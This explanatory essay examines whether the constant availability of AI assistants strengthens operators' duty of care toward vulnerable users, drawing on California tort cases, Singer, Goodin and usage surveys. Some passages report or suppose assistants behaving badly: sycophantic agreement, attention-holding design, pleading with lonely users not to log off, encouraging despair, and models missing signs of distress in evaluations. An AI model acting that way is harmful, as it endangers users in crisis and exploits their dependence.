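# Does constant availability change an assistant's duty of care toward vulnerable users?

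## Duty of care, vulnerable users and constant availability

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to a particular person or group. Drivers owe one to other road users, doctors to their patients, and schools to their pupils. The spread of AI assistants, meaning conversational AI systems open to the public such as ChatGPT, Claude or the companion app Replika, has raised the question of what their makers owe to the people who confide in them. These assistants are constantly available, in that they don't tire and users can reach them at any hour, without waiting and at almost no cost. Courts and philosophers have long debated rescues that demand little of the rescuer, reliance on helpers, and what a helper must do on learning that someone is in danger, but they have nearly always had in mind helpers who are available for only part of the day.

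"Duty of care" has a moral sense and a legal sense. A person has a moral duty of care toward someone when failing to take a reasonable precaution would wrong them, whether or not a court would hear the case. The legal duty is narrower because it exists only where the injured person can sue over the missing precaution, which excludes many clear moral failings.

### Negligence and the rule on rescue

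Negligence is the civil wrong of injuring someone through carelessness. In *The Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), a case about a student whom a classmate stabbed, the Supreme Court of California said a claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and damages. This means that the defendant owed the claimant care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused an injury for which a court can award money. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces the UK duty to the 1932 case of Donoghue, which requires reasonable care toward one's "neighbours", the people whom one's acts or omissions closely affect.

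Much of the difficulty in suing technology companies lies in establishing causation and harm. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes how video game makers fended off lawsuits by arguing that a player's existing tendencies had caused the damage, or that nobody could have foreseen a suicide. Courts also offer fewer remedies for purely emotional harm, so a user who only became lonelier might have no claim even if the company was careless.

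California's courts have worked out the limits of the duty of care in some detail. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, Justice Kruger (2021) explained that, by default, people must use reasonable care in their own activities so as not to create an unreasonable risk to others, but someone who did not create a danger generally has no duty to act. For example, a person who comes across a drowning stranger usually has no legal duty to help. Kruger granted that this rule can produce morally questionable results, but gave three reasons it has lasted. It protects people's freedom to choose whether to aid a stranger, judges would struggle to set a standard of unselfishness, and no workable rule covers the case where fifty people could have helped and none did.

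The rule has exceptions. A legislature can impose a duty by statute. A person who begins to help, or promises to, may have an assumed duty to continue with reasonable care, because someone may now be relying on that help. Special relationships, such as that between an innkeeper and a guest, also oblige one party to protect the other. In the stabbing case, the Supreme Court of California said that in these relationships one party depends on the other for protection, and the other has superior control over the means of providing it. The relationship has boundaries, so the duty is owed to a limited community and not to the public at large. Often the party who owes the duty also profits from the arrangement. The court therefore held that universities must take reasonable care to protect enrolled students from foreseeable violence during curricular activities. It had earlier refused to find a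 special relationship between police officers and the citizens of their district.

A company that runs an assistant only partly fits this description. It earns money from its users and controls the replies. Having an account separates users from the general public, but because anyone with a phone can open one, users are a limited community only in a loose sense. Dependence varies widely from one user to the next, and the company has no control over a user's physical surroundings.

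In *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, Chief Justice Lucas (1988) considered a claim by the parents of a 24-year-old man who had died by suicide after receiving counselling from his pastors. The court declined to require counsellors who are not therapists to refer suicidal people to professionals. Control over a person's surroundings weighed heavily in the decision, and foreseeing the danger, or even knowing of it, did not by itself create a special relationship. Until then, California's courts had placed a duty to prevent suicide only on psychiatrists and hospitals caring for a suicidal patient. Lucas worried that a broader duty would stifle free counselling and deter the people who most needed it. He also stressed that the pastors' help was voluntary and noncommercial, which a subscription business would find it hard to claim about its own service.

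Kruger noted that the ordinary duty of reasonable care still applies when the defendant's own conduct increased the risk. So a claim that an assistant's replies deepened a user's despair does not require a special relationship, but a claim that the company failed to help as a user's condition worsened requires a special relationship, an assumed duty or a statute. If constant availability changes anything in law, it probably does so mainly for claims about a failure to help.

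### Whose duty, and whose conduct

The duty belongs to the operator, the company that makes an assistant available and can change how it behaves. An assistant has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that clinicians sign on to a duty of care with enforceable legal boundaries, while AI systems do not. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes the resulting accountability gap, in which interpretation and judgement fall to people who may already be vulnerable. Placing the duty on the operator is the obvious way to close this gap. If one company builds the underlying model and another sells the app, both can be operators, and each is answerable for what it can change.

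In a case with lower stakes, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for misinformation from the airline's own chatbot. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) presents the ruling as a warning to other firms. The same study tested older and newer models with questions about responsibility. GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 all produced answers that placed responsibility on people and organisations. Those answers reflect how the companies trained the models and don't establish who is liable.

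Saying that an assistant encouraged a user or missed a warning is a convenient way to describe its output and implies no intention in the software. *Acting with AI* (2026) builds a legal test on this way of talking. Its "Reasonable Agent" standard defines the developer's duty of care through norms for how a system should plan and act alongside a person, so a court can ask what a carefully built assistant would have done at the same point in the conversation. The paper proposes this standard to address a problem with foreseeability, since a language model's replies are probabilistic and neither the developer nor the user may be able to predict which one will cause harm.

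That problem is less serious for duty than for the later elements. In a case about one student's attack on another, the Supreme Court of California asked whether that general category of harm was foreseeable, not whether the university could have predicted the particular attack. An operator that knows some of its users write about suicide can foresee the relevant category of harm well enough. *Acting with AI* accepts that general foreseeability helps establish a duty, and doubts only that it can settle how to divide fault afterwards.

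### What constant availability consists of

Constant availability covers four things that can occur separately: open hours, the price to the user, the cost to the operator of one more conversation, and the absence of fatigue. A crisis line, where people answer calls or messages from those in acute distress, may be open all night and free to the caller, but each additional call still occupies a counsellor, and counsellors tire. A paperback can be read at any hour, and rereading it costs the publisher nothing, but the book receives no information about its reader.

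Of the four, price varies the most. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested six models, of which three were free online and three required a subscription. Even a subscription costs little compared with medical care, and the low price seems to attract users. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) reports a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults. Among those who had recently used AI for health information, 27% did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% could not.

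The operator's cost matters for a different reason. California's courts consider the burden on the defendant, among other factors, when they decide whether to limit a duty. One more automated exchange costs an operator very little, but protecting users can cost much more. Although showing a crisis line's number is cheap, the operator has to pay for a trained person's time to read a worrying conversation and decide what to do.

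A friend who has listened for three hours eventually tires and suggests sleep, a doctor, or at least carrying on tomorrow. This benefit of fatigue is easy to overlook because fatigue looks like a defect in people. Software doesn't tire, so it has no such stopping point unless the operator builds one in.

Constant availability often comes with other, separate features. Assistants reply to the individual, many remember earlier conversations, and some are designed to hold the user's attention. A family doctor also replies to patients and remembers them, but is available only during office hours. A television series can hold attention without knowing its viewer. An assistant with its memory switched off is just as available as before. The distinction matters for assigning duties because if one of these features causes harm, the remedy is to change that feature. Limiting the assistant's hours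 would not address the cause.

Legislators have been most concerned about design that holds users' attention. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, links emotional harm to sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), prolonged conversations and weak mechanisms for ending them, but finds little evidence yet of a causal connection across the population. The nearest legal comparison may be a bar's duty to its customers. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) explains that a business serving alcohol must take steps to keep its customers safe because it profits from each further drink while drinking weakens their judgement. That argument rests on the seller's incentive and the drinker's state, so it would apply whatever the bar's opening hours.

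### Vulnerability as a trait and as a state

A vulnerable user is more likely than most to be harmed, or less able to protect themselves. Vulnerability can be lasting, as it is for children and people with a serious mental illness, or temporary. An adult with a job, friends and no diagnosis can be vulnerable when awake and distressed at 3 a.m., and fine by lunchtime. Saltz and Leibowicz note that suicidal risk can rise and fall within a single conversation.

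An operator can try to identify children by checking ages when an account opens, but no check at sign-up will identify an adult who is vulnerable at 3 a.m. The signs appear only in the conversation, and they are often faint. Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers to write conversations in which a user asks for everyday help while mentioning five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. When all five signs came in one message, four of the six models (DeepSeek V4, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3) replied as the support workers thought right in only 26–59% of conversations. When the same signs were spread over the conversation, the figure dropped to 3–6%. Two Claude models did much better, at 59–87% with the signs spread out, which suggests that the failure depends at least partly on how companies build and train their systems.

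Clinicians also find it hard to predict suicide. Peart and colleagues report on 1,538 people in the UK who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last meeting, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. A duty of care means taking reasonable steps, and it would be unreasonable to require an operator to predict suicides that clinicians cannot.

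### How many people use assistants for emotional support

Estimates of how common it is to use chatbots for emotional support range from under 3% to more than a third, mostly because surveys ask different groups different questions. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). About half used chatbots, roughly a quarter used them daily, and 4% used them almost constantly. Ten percent of all adults used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from them (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

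Broader survey questions produce higher figures. Peart and colleagues cite a UK survey in which 33% had used assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation, and another in which 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Of that 37%, two thirds found it beneficial, while 11% reported receiving harmful information about suicide. Counting only people who already use generative AI also raises the share. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adult users turn to it for this kind of help, as do almost half of those with severe psychological distress.

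Evidence on how many young people turn to chatbots for emotional support conflicts. The Washington Times (2026) reports a study by the research organisation RAND in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought help from chatbots when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. That is about 8.2 million people, nearly two-thirds of whom had told no one, according to KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026). By contrast, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England in which only 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of those also had help from elsewhere. The American sample was older and its question covered ordinary bad moods, which may explain part of the gap. Although few of the English students used chatbots this way,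 use was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people, according to *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026).

Acute crises are rarer. Peart and colleagues quote an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

Ease of access was the most common reason UK users gave for turning to a chatbot, at 41%, ahead of long waits for other support at 24%. But in Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*, a small poll from September 2025, 74% of those who had used AI for emotional support would have had someone else to talk to without it, and 17% would not. The poll did not establish whether that person would be available in the middle of the night.

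### Five reasons why availability might matter

Each of the following could give an operator a stronger duty than an author or broadcaster has, and each could fail even if the others hold.

1. **Help is cheap:** a company that can protect someone at trivial cost has little excuse for not doing so, a thought that the philosopher Peter Singer pressed with his example of a drowning child.
2. **People come to rely on it:** a user who has learned that the assistant always answers may stop looking for help elsewhere, and is then worse off if it fails.
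3. **The system learns who is at risk:** users disclose their distress as they type, so the operator has, or could have, knowledge of a danger to a particular person.
4. **No one else is open:** at some hours the assistant may be the only source of help within reach.
5. **Exposure has no natural end:** with no closing time and no tired listener, a harmful exchange can continue for as long as the user keeps typing.

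## Singer's drowning child: does cheap help create a stronger duty?

Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) in November 1971, when at least nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medical care. He argued that people in rich countries were wrong not to give away far more of their money. He asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning, and argued that they ought to wade in because muddying their clothes is trivial next to a child's death. If people owe help that takes so little from them, an assistant that can answer one more message with almost no effort looks like a very clear case.

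The pond only illustrates the argument, which Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *Study Guide*, reconstruct in four premises:

1. It is very bad when people suffer or die for want of food, shelter or medical care.
2. People in rich countries can prevent some of this by giving to effective charities.
3. Much of what they buy instead has no moral significance.
4. Anyone who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant ought to do so.

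It follows that they ought to give the money away. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Singer believed a more demanding version of it, which requires people to help until they would be giving up something as important as the harm they prevent. He argued from the weaker version because almost nobody would reject it. In a later postscript, he conceded to the philosopher John Arthur that people can too easily avoid the weaker version's demands, since someone could believe, without being obviously irrational, that dressing fashionably is morally significant.

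On either version, the duty doesn't depend on distance or on how many other people could help, so the presence of others around the pond doesn't excuse a passer-by.

### When the next act of help costs almost nothing

The argument applies to an operator with few changes. A user's death by suicide is very bad. The operator can sometimes help prevent one by having the assistant give a crisis line's number or training it not to encourage despair. Doing this in one more conversation costs almost nothing, so the operator ought to do it.

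The second premise is the easiest to doubt here, because nobody can be sure that a particular user is in danger or that a particular message will help. Chappell and Meissner consider a similar doubt about charity. A passer-by who suspects that the child is only playing may still have to wade in if the chance of helping is high enough relative to the sacrifice and risk. So the less a helper has to give up, the lower the chance of success needed to make help worth attempting. Someone who gives up nothing should act on a faint sign of danger, even though someone who would lose a day's work could reasonably wait for good evidence.

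But the user also bears some of the burden. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% is right, a crisis message shown to all of ChatGPT's weekly users would reach roughly 666 other people for each one who shows explicit signs of suicidal intent. The operator would hardly notice the expense, but the message would interrupt most of the 666 unnecessarily, and some who later needed it would probably have learned to ignore it.

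### Whether low cost strengthens the duty or removes an excuse

Under Singer's principle, the duty to help may lapse if helping would mean giving up something significant, and otherwise it holds. Nothing in the principle makes the duty stronger as the sacrifice becomes even smaller.

Suppose two people pass a drowning child, one wearing an old raincoat and the other a suit that cost several thousand dollars. Chappell and Meissner think that even someone in such a suit must wade in. The child has the same claim on both passers-by. The one in the raincoat just has a weaker excuse for walking on, and may well deserve more blame if he does. Chappell and Meissner separate blame from duty in a related case, arguing that people have as much reason to save a distant child as a nearby one, but that ignoring the child in front of them shows a worse lack of concern. The same distinction applies when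 a rescue costs one person more than another.

Pointing out that help would have required no sacrifice is a good answer to an excuse but a poor argument for a stronger duty. It does widen the range of things a helper owes. When helping requires less sacrifice, less likely benefits become worth pursuing and, on Singer's more demanding version, so does preventing smaller harms. An operator might then owe its users many small precautions that nobody would expect of a tired friend, though none would be a stronger duty than the friend's duty to call an ambulance.

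Singer's conclusion also falls short of a duty of care because, as he explained in a footnote, he used "obligation" to mean only what a person ought to do. A duty of care is owed to someone in particular, so getting from "the operator ought to help" to "the operator owes this user help" takes a further argument. The principle also applies to anyone who could prevent the same harm with as little sacrifice, including a phone manufacturer or a broadcaster, so it does not single out operators. Constant availability matters under this principle only because it creates more occasions on which help is possible.

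Some philosophers deny that the pond supports a general principle of this kind. *The nature and limits of the duty of rescue* treats rescue as a separate duty of justice that arises from a direct physical encounter, and rejects deriving it from a wider requirement to prevent harm. On that account, an operator has no duty of rescue toward its users because it never meets them. One could argue that a conversation is close enough to an encounter, since a message that reads "I can't do this any more" is addressed to the assistant more directly than a newspaper report of a famine is addressed to its readers. Anyone who argued this would need to explain why physical presence seemed important.

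### Repeated rescues

People rarely come across drowning children, so always wading in to save them would require little sacrifice over a lifetime. But poverty is constant, and Chappell and Meissner suggest that a better comparison is an endless line of ponds, each with a drowning child. In that case, they say, it may not seem so wrong to take a break sometimes, even though a child will drown.

Singer's principle allows some breaks. He accepted that people who wear themselves out become less effective, and a rescuer who eats, sleeps and sees friends may save more children in the long run. But the best schedule for saving lives might still leave no room for having children or for more than the bare minimum of friendship. The weaker version of the principle doesn't require such significant losses. Yet no single rescue causes them; they accumulate over many rescues, as seconds add up to a lifetime.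 Chappell and Meissner therefore propose asking whether an act of help belongs to a pattern that requires significant sacrifice overall, as well as how much sacrifice the act requires by itself.

An assistant doesn't need sleep or give up family life, so neither reason for resting applies to it. The operator's costs do add up, but much faster for some kinds of help than for others. If an automated check adds a tenth of a cent to each conversation, a billion conversations cost an extra million dollars, which a company of that size can easily afford. If a trained person spends ten minutes reading one conversation for each user in OpenAI's 0.15%, the work takes 250 hours a week for every million users, or about six full-time staff. A service with a billion weekly users would need more than 6,000.

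A company can't use exhaustion as an excuse for not helping, and lost profit is a weaker excuse than a lost chance to raise a family. But the money it spends on helping could have other uses, such as keeping the service free for people who can't afford care. For an operator, the limit on repeated rescue is therefore its budget, which restricts human review far more than automated replies.

If an assistant responds to every faint sign of distress by sending the user to a crisis line, the counsellors there face the endless row of ponds. The assistant never tires, but the counsellors could easily wear out, and callers in the most danger might wait longer as a result. An operator that considered only the burden on itself would miss these effects.

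### Goodin on dependence

Singer's argument gives everyone the same reason to help. The political philosopher Robert Goodin tried to explain why particular people have duties to particular others, as parents do to their children and doctors to their patients. In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, Goodin (1985) argued that these duties come from the vulnerability of the person who benefits, rather than from a voluntary commitment, as the traditional explanation holds. In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, a book from the same year, he pointed out that many more people are vulnerable to our choices than we have ever made promises to.

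*The Vulnerability Principle*, an online essay on the book, quotes his central claim that people acquire special responsibilities toward others to the extent that those others are specially vulnerable to, or dependent on, their choices. In this sense, a person is always vulnerable to someone in particular, with respect to a particular harm, and that someone must have an effective choice about whether the harm occurs. The duty therefore depends on the helper's special ability as well as on the other person's need. If a passenger stops breathing on a plane, a nurse on board has a duty to attempt resuscitation that someone who never learned how does not have.

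*The Stranger Ethic* recounts a case from Richard Flathman that Goodin also discusses. A seriously injured person tells a stranger, the only other person nearby, to call an ambulance. The stranger has to call even though he never agreed to help anyone. If a dozen capable people were nearby, the injured person would depend less on the stranger.

Availability matters here in a way it did not for Singer. Someone in despair at 3 a.m., whose friends are asleep and whose doctor's surgery is shut, may depend on an assistant much as the injured person depends on the stranger. The operator could not then excuse itself by saying that it built the assistant for homework and never agreed to look after anyone. The duty would extend only to what the operator is able to do, so it would cover what the assistant writes and where it directs the user, but not staying with them in person until morning.

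Calling an assistant "the only thing open" is often an exaggeration, since some crisis lines are open all night. But these lines do little to reduce a user's dependence on the assistant if the user doesn't know about them or is too ashamed to call. Most of the young Americans in the RAND study who turned to chatbots had told no one. For them the assistant may be the only helper in practice, and telling them which other services are open is probably the most useful thing it can do.

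The duty would be stronger still if the assistant had displaced other help. Suppose a man used to call his sister on bad nights but now types to an assistant because it never sounds sleepy. After a year, he and his sister have lost the habit of talking on those nights. If the assistant then doesn't help him, he is worse off than if it had never existed, and the operator helped make him dependent on it. Even someone who thinks our only duty is to do no harm might object to the operator's part in this.

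The claim that assistants displace other help on any scale is a hypothesis. Most people in the Verasight poll could have talked to someone else instead, which fits with assistants replacing friends but also with people using both. In the English school survey, few pupils used chatbots for support, and nearly all of those who did had other help too, which suggests that assistants aren't displacing it. Surveys that ask people once can't settle the question. A study would have to follow the same users over time and record whom they called.

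According to Panitch and Horne in *Vulnerability, Health Care, and Need*, Goodin also held that people in a position to exploit someone have a special obligation not to. An operator that made its assistant plead with a lonely user not to log off would violate that obligation even if every reply were kind. Goodin also preferred public institutions to private ones for meeting basic needs, because private helpers can refuse arbitrarily and so leave dependent people more vulnerable. An operator, for example, can raise its prices or withdraw a model. In the case of the man who no longer calls his sister, Goodin's reasoning supports both duties for the operator and funding for a public service he could use instead.

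Panitch and Horne themselves think that vulnerability is a "mere middle-man". They argue that being vulnerable means being at risk of some harm, so the duty comes from the harm and the unmet need behind it, and the word "vulnerable" adds only rhetorical force. They object to using vulnerability to justify welfare states, but accept that it helps explain what we personally owe to people who depend on us. An operator with millions of users doesn't fit neatly into either case. Even if they are right about where duties come from, dependence still helps identify who should act, which Singer's principle leaves open.

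### The library objection

One objection is that if constant availability created duties, publishers would have them toward anyone who keeps a book at hand. A book about depression on a bedside table is at least as available as an assistant, but few people think its publisher owes the reader much, and American courts have mostly declined to hold publishers liable for what their books contain.

Both theories allow a distinction between the book and the assistant. By the time somebody opens the book at 3 a.m., the publisher has no choice left to make. It could have printed a crisis line's number inside the cover, and on Singer's view perhaps it should have, but its power to prevent harm to this reader mostly ended with the printing. Goodin's relation is also missing, because the reader is not vulnerable to any decision the publisher can still make. The assistant, by contrast, produces a new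 reply to what the user writes, under instructions the operator can still change.

The objection nevertheless succeeds against availability alone. A library's shelves and its librarian are available for the same hours, but only the librarian has a reason to act when a reader is in tears at closing time, because she can notice the reader and respond. A search engine falls somewhere in between, since it is always available and receives the query, but usually gets less information about the person than an assistant does over a long conversation. When a helper can notice and respond, availability adds to its duties by giving it more occasions to do so and by making it more likely that no one else is there.

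### Do duties penalise those who help?

If the duty falls only on services that engage with distressed people, a company can avoid it by refusing to engage. Jai Dhyani described this pattern in a 2015 blog post, "The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics", named after the reading of quantum mechanics in which observation plays a special role. People who even notice a problem are blamed for it, while those who ignore it are not. One of his examples, which *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics vs Quantifying Sacred Values* (2022) retells, is a 2010 New York programme that helped some homeless people and tracked others as a control group without helping them. Critics accused the city of treating vulnerable people as guinea pigs, although the programme helped as many people as it could.

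The same worry arises in law. Rathi (2026), in *Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics*, connects Dhyani's idea to an essay by Elias Kunnas, who finds the same trap wherever acting creates liability and doing nothing does not. The ordinary rule on rescue has this structure because it makes an exception for people who begin to help. Chief Justice Lucas had a similar concern about the pastors' free counselling. An operator facing the same incentive could program its assistant to end any conversation that turned sad.

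Singer would answer that a company that refuses to help is in no better moral position if it could have helped just as easily. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* goes further and argues that anyone who doesn't contribute wrongs both the people they fail to help and the people who have to do more as a result. On this view, the helpers are right to complain of unfair treatment, but they still have to help. This is a good moral reply, but it is of little use to a company's lawyers, who will base their advice on the liability the company actually faces.

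We can use Goodin's account to tell when the complaint is justified. The people in New York's control group were apparently no worse off because the city tracked them, and they did not come to depend on it, so it is hard to see why tracking them should add to the city's duties. The man who stopped calling his sister, however, came to depend on the assistant, and asking the operator to take care of him is a response to a change the operator helped make in his life. He also pays a subscription, so the comparison with an unpaid volunteer is weak.

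A company will rarely stop serving distressed users just because it has to take cheap precautions, since complying costs less than losing them, but it might stop if a person had to read every worrying conversation. Anyone designing the duty has to consider what companies will do to avoid it, including the possibility that they will refuse to help users who have nowhere else to go.

### Two services, one of which closes at 10 p.m.

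Suppose two assistants charge the same price and give identical replies. One is always available and the other closes at 10 p.m. A user writes at 9 p.m. that life isn't worth living, and writes again at 2 a.m.

Singer's principle requires the same of both operators at 9 p.m., since each can help equally easily. Being closed at 2 a.m. does not excuse the second operator. If it could prevent serious harm by staying open, at little sacrifice, it ought to do so. But if typing through the night does users more harm than good, the first operator ought to close overnight. In either case, the second could put a crisis line's number on the screen that users see after ten.

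Goodin's account distinguishes between the two services. The user of the round-the-clock service may have nobody else at 2 a.m., and may have let other sources of help lapse because this one always answers, so its operator has the greater responsibility at night. Users of the other service know when it closes and have a reason to keep a friend's number handy. But its operator also has a responsibility at 9:58 p.m., when someone in crisis is about to lose the conversation. It should warn them well before closing and tell them who else can help at that hour.

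If a duty to rescue requires a physical encounter, neither operator has that duty, whatever its hours, and anything they owe users must come from another source, such as a promise. An advertisement reading "always here for you" might count as a promise, and only the first operator could honestly run it. If the only duty is to do no harm, both operators owe the same care in each reply, although the first has more hours in which to get a reply wrong.

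Under the pattern Dhyani described, the public would blame the first operator for whatever happened at 2 a.m. and would not think of the second. If courts did the same, the first operator could protect itself by closing at 10 p.m., even if staying open would be better for its users.

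## The mushroom guide and the radio contest: what books and broadcasts owe

Books and records were available at any hour long before assistants were, and American courts have heard many claims from people who were harmed after trusting or imitating them. Nearly all of those claims failed. One of the few that succeeded was against a radio station, over a contest it broadcast on a single day.

### A book that nobody had to check

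In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts in California cooked and ate wild mushrooms after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to identify which kinds were safe. Both needed liver transplants. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that one of them, Winter, had no symptoms until after the hospital called him in. They sued the book's American publisher, G.P. Putnam's Sons. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text.

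The plaintiffs lost in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Judge Sneed first considered the claim that the book was a defective product. If it was, Putnam would have faced strict liability, which makes a seller pay for injuries from a defective product however careful it was. Sneed answered that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas are not. Product law was written with things like tyres, cars and insecticides in mind, and it makes manufacturers pay without fault partly because they are best placed to bear the cost of accidents. Sneed admitted that this can discourage new products, but he found it much more disturbing that people might lose access to new ideas. Few authors would explain how to cut down trees or keep bees if they had to pay for every accident that followed.

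The two readers proposed a narrower rule that would cover only books with instructions for dangerous activities. Sneed doubted that any judge could apply it, because ideas often come with proposed actions, and a book on how to exercise properly is hard to separate from one on how to live a good life.

The readers' remaining claim was negligence. They argued that Putnam should have checked the book's accuracy, but Sneed held that publishers have no duty to do so. Other courts had already rejected claims by a nursing student who tried a remedy from her textbook and by investors who relied on inaccurate financial publications. But a publisher can choose to take on that duty. *Good Housekeeping* magazine could be held liable for a defective product because it had independently examined it and given it a seal of approval. An operator that advertised its assistant as clinically tested would be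 doing something similar.

Sneed also refused to require a warning that the book might be incomplete. Putnam would have had to check the contents to know what to warn about, and Sneed had just rejected a duty to check them.

Much of this reasoning protects a company that passes on other people's words. Operators look more like authors than like Putnam because their own systems compose the replies. The case did not decide what the book's two authors owed.

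### Why a chart is different

The readers' best argument was that the mushroom guide resembled aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. One was a California court, in a case about a chart that left out the highest ground near a landing site. Like the guide, a chart describes natural features to someone doing something dangerous, and the user can die if it is wrong.

Sneed thought a chart was more like a compass. Both are technical tools, and a compass that points the wrong way can lead its owner off a cliff. The mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. He suggested in passing that software might belong with the compass if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

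The distinction is less clear than he made it sound. A forager who compares a mushroom with a photograph is using the page much as a pilot uses a chart, and may be no better able to spot a mistake. A more convincing difference is how much judgement is left to the user. A reader of the guide has to compare several descriptions and decide which one fits, whereas an app that names the mushroom from a picture leaves very little to decide. Public Citizen's *Mushrooming Risk* (2024) reports that people who relied solely on AI to identify wild mushrooms were hospitalised.

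An assistant can fall on either side of Sneed's line within one conversation. It works like an instrument when it converts a dose from one unit to another, but it is much closer to a book when it discusses grief. The central issue in Raine v. OpenAI is whether an assistant as a whole counts as a product. Constant availability has no bearing on that question, since pilots and foragers can also consult their charts and guides whenever they like.

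### The race to find Don Steele

In July 1970 the Los Angeles station KHJ, which had 48% of the city's teenage radio audience, ran a promotion to increase that share. A disc jockey called "The Real Don Steele" drove around in a conspicuous red car while the station announced where he was heading. The first listener to reach him and meet a condition, such as answering a question, won cash and a short interview on air. One announcement included a warning "so that you can get your kids out of the street".

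Two teenagers, aged 17 and 19, arrived separately at one stop and found that someone had already won. Each decided to follow Steele to the next. They drove at up to 80 miles an hour, competing to be closest to his car, and heard the station announce that he was heading to Thousand Oaks with more money. As Steele left the freeway, one of them forced another car onto the central divider, where it overturned and killed the man inside. The 17-year-old stopped briefly to tell a police officer about the crash, then continued after Steele and collected a prize.

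The man's wife and children sued, and a jury awarded them $300,000 against the station's owner and the 19-year-old. The Supreme Court of California unanimously upheld the verdict in *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975). The owner had argued that it had no duty to control how other people drove because it had no special relationship with anyone involved. Justice Mosk replied that this rule protects people who merely fail to help. KHJ had created the danger, so it owed ordinary care to anyone its contest might injure.

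Mosk also thought the danger was foreseeable. The contest rewarded speed and ran during the school holidays, and Steele testified that he had previously noticed cars following him from stop to stop. The station pointed out that nobody had been hurt before. Mosk answered that if this were a defence, the first victim of any danger could never recover damages.

The owner warned that shops would soon be liable for customers who hurried to a sale. Mosk answered that shoppers rush because goods are scarce, whereas KHJ had created a race on public roads and then sped it up by "repeated importuning" over the air.

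Live prompting therefore mattered a great deal. The announcement about Thousand Oaks reached the two drivers during the chase, when they were most likely to act on it. Foreseeability mattered too, but it can't alone explain the different outcomes, because anyone could foresee that a mistake in a mushroom guide might poison a reader. The station's power to stop probably also counted. Mosk didn't make it a separate requirement, but he noted that KHJ could have entertained its listeners with a safer contest. The station could also have given vaguer directions or called the race off between announcements, while Putnam could do nothing about copies it had already sold. When Winter's lawyers cited the contest, Sneed dismissed the comparison in a footnote, saying that a publisher's role bore no resemblance to it.

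Assistants don't fit the radio precedent exactly. The user normally writes first, and an assistant that answers a question isn't urging anyone to do anything. The person most at risk is also usually the user, not a bystander like the man who died in the radio case. But if an assistant repeatedly encouraged a despairing user to act on that despair, its operator would look far more like KHJ than like Putnam.

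### Free speech and the troubled listener

KHJ argued in its defence that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Mosk briefly rejected the argument, saying the Amendment does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". Musicians have had much more success with this defence.

In 1984 John McCollum, a 19-year-old with alcohol and emotional problems, died by suicide during a night of listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. His family sued Osbourne and CBS, the record company. They said the songs presented suicide as acceptable and even desirable, that Osbourne addressed the listener as "you", and that he knowingly appealed to troubled young people. They claimed this amounted to a special relationship between Osbourne and his fans.

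In *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (1988), Justice Croskey of the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of the case, mainly on free-speech grounds. Speech loses its protection as incitement only if the speaker means to bring about an imminent unlawful act and is likely to succeed. The songs contained no instruction to act at a particular time, and reasonable people don't take lyrics as orders. Croskey applied the protection to claims for damages as well as to bans, because artists who fear being sued will censor themselves. He added that listeners have their own right to hear what artists choose to express.

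Croskey also said that the family would have lost even without the First Amendment, because Osbourne and CBS owed John no duty of care. In California's courts, a fairly weak indication of danger may be enough to create a duty if simple measures can prevent the harm, but if prevention would be a great burden, the danger must be much easier to foresee. Here, prevention meant discouraging musicians from releasing dark songs to anyone because a few listeners might react badly. Croskey called that "simply not acceptable to a free and democratic society". He distinguished the case from the KHJ contest because Osbourne had recorded his music years earlier, so there was no "real time" urging and no "dynamic interaction" with particular listeners.

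In October 1992 the US Supreme Court refused to revive two similar suits from Georgia, brought by other families, according to the Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1992). The protection has limits, however. Freedom Forum's *When Publishers Are Responsible for Harm* contrasts the mushroom case with a 1997 decision that let a lawsuit proceed against the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers.

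Croskey's concern about artistic freedom depends partly on a record being the same for everyone who plays it. Osbourne could have protected a listener like John only by changing the song for all his other listeners. An operator can change one user's reply without changing anyone else's. Protecting one person therefore burdens other users much less, so under the elastic approach a weaker sign of danger should be enough to create a duty.

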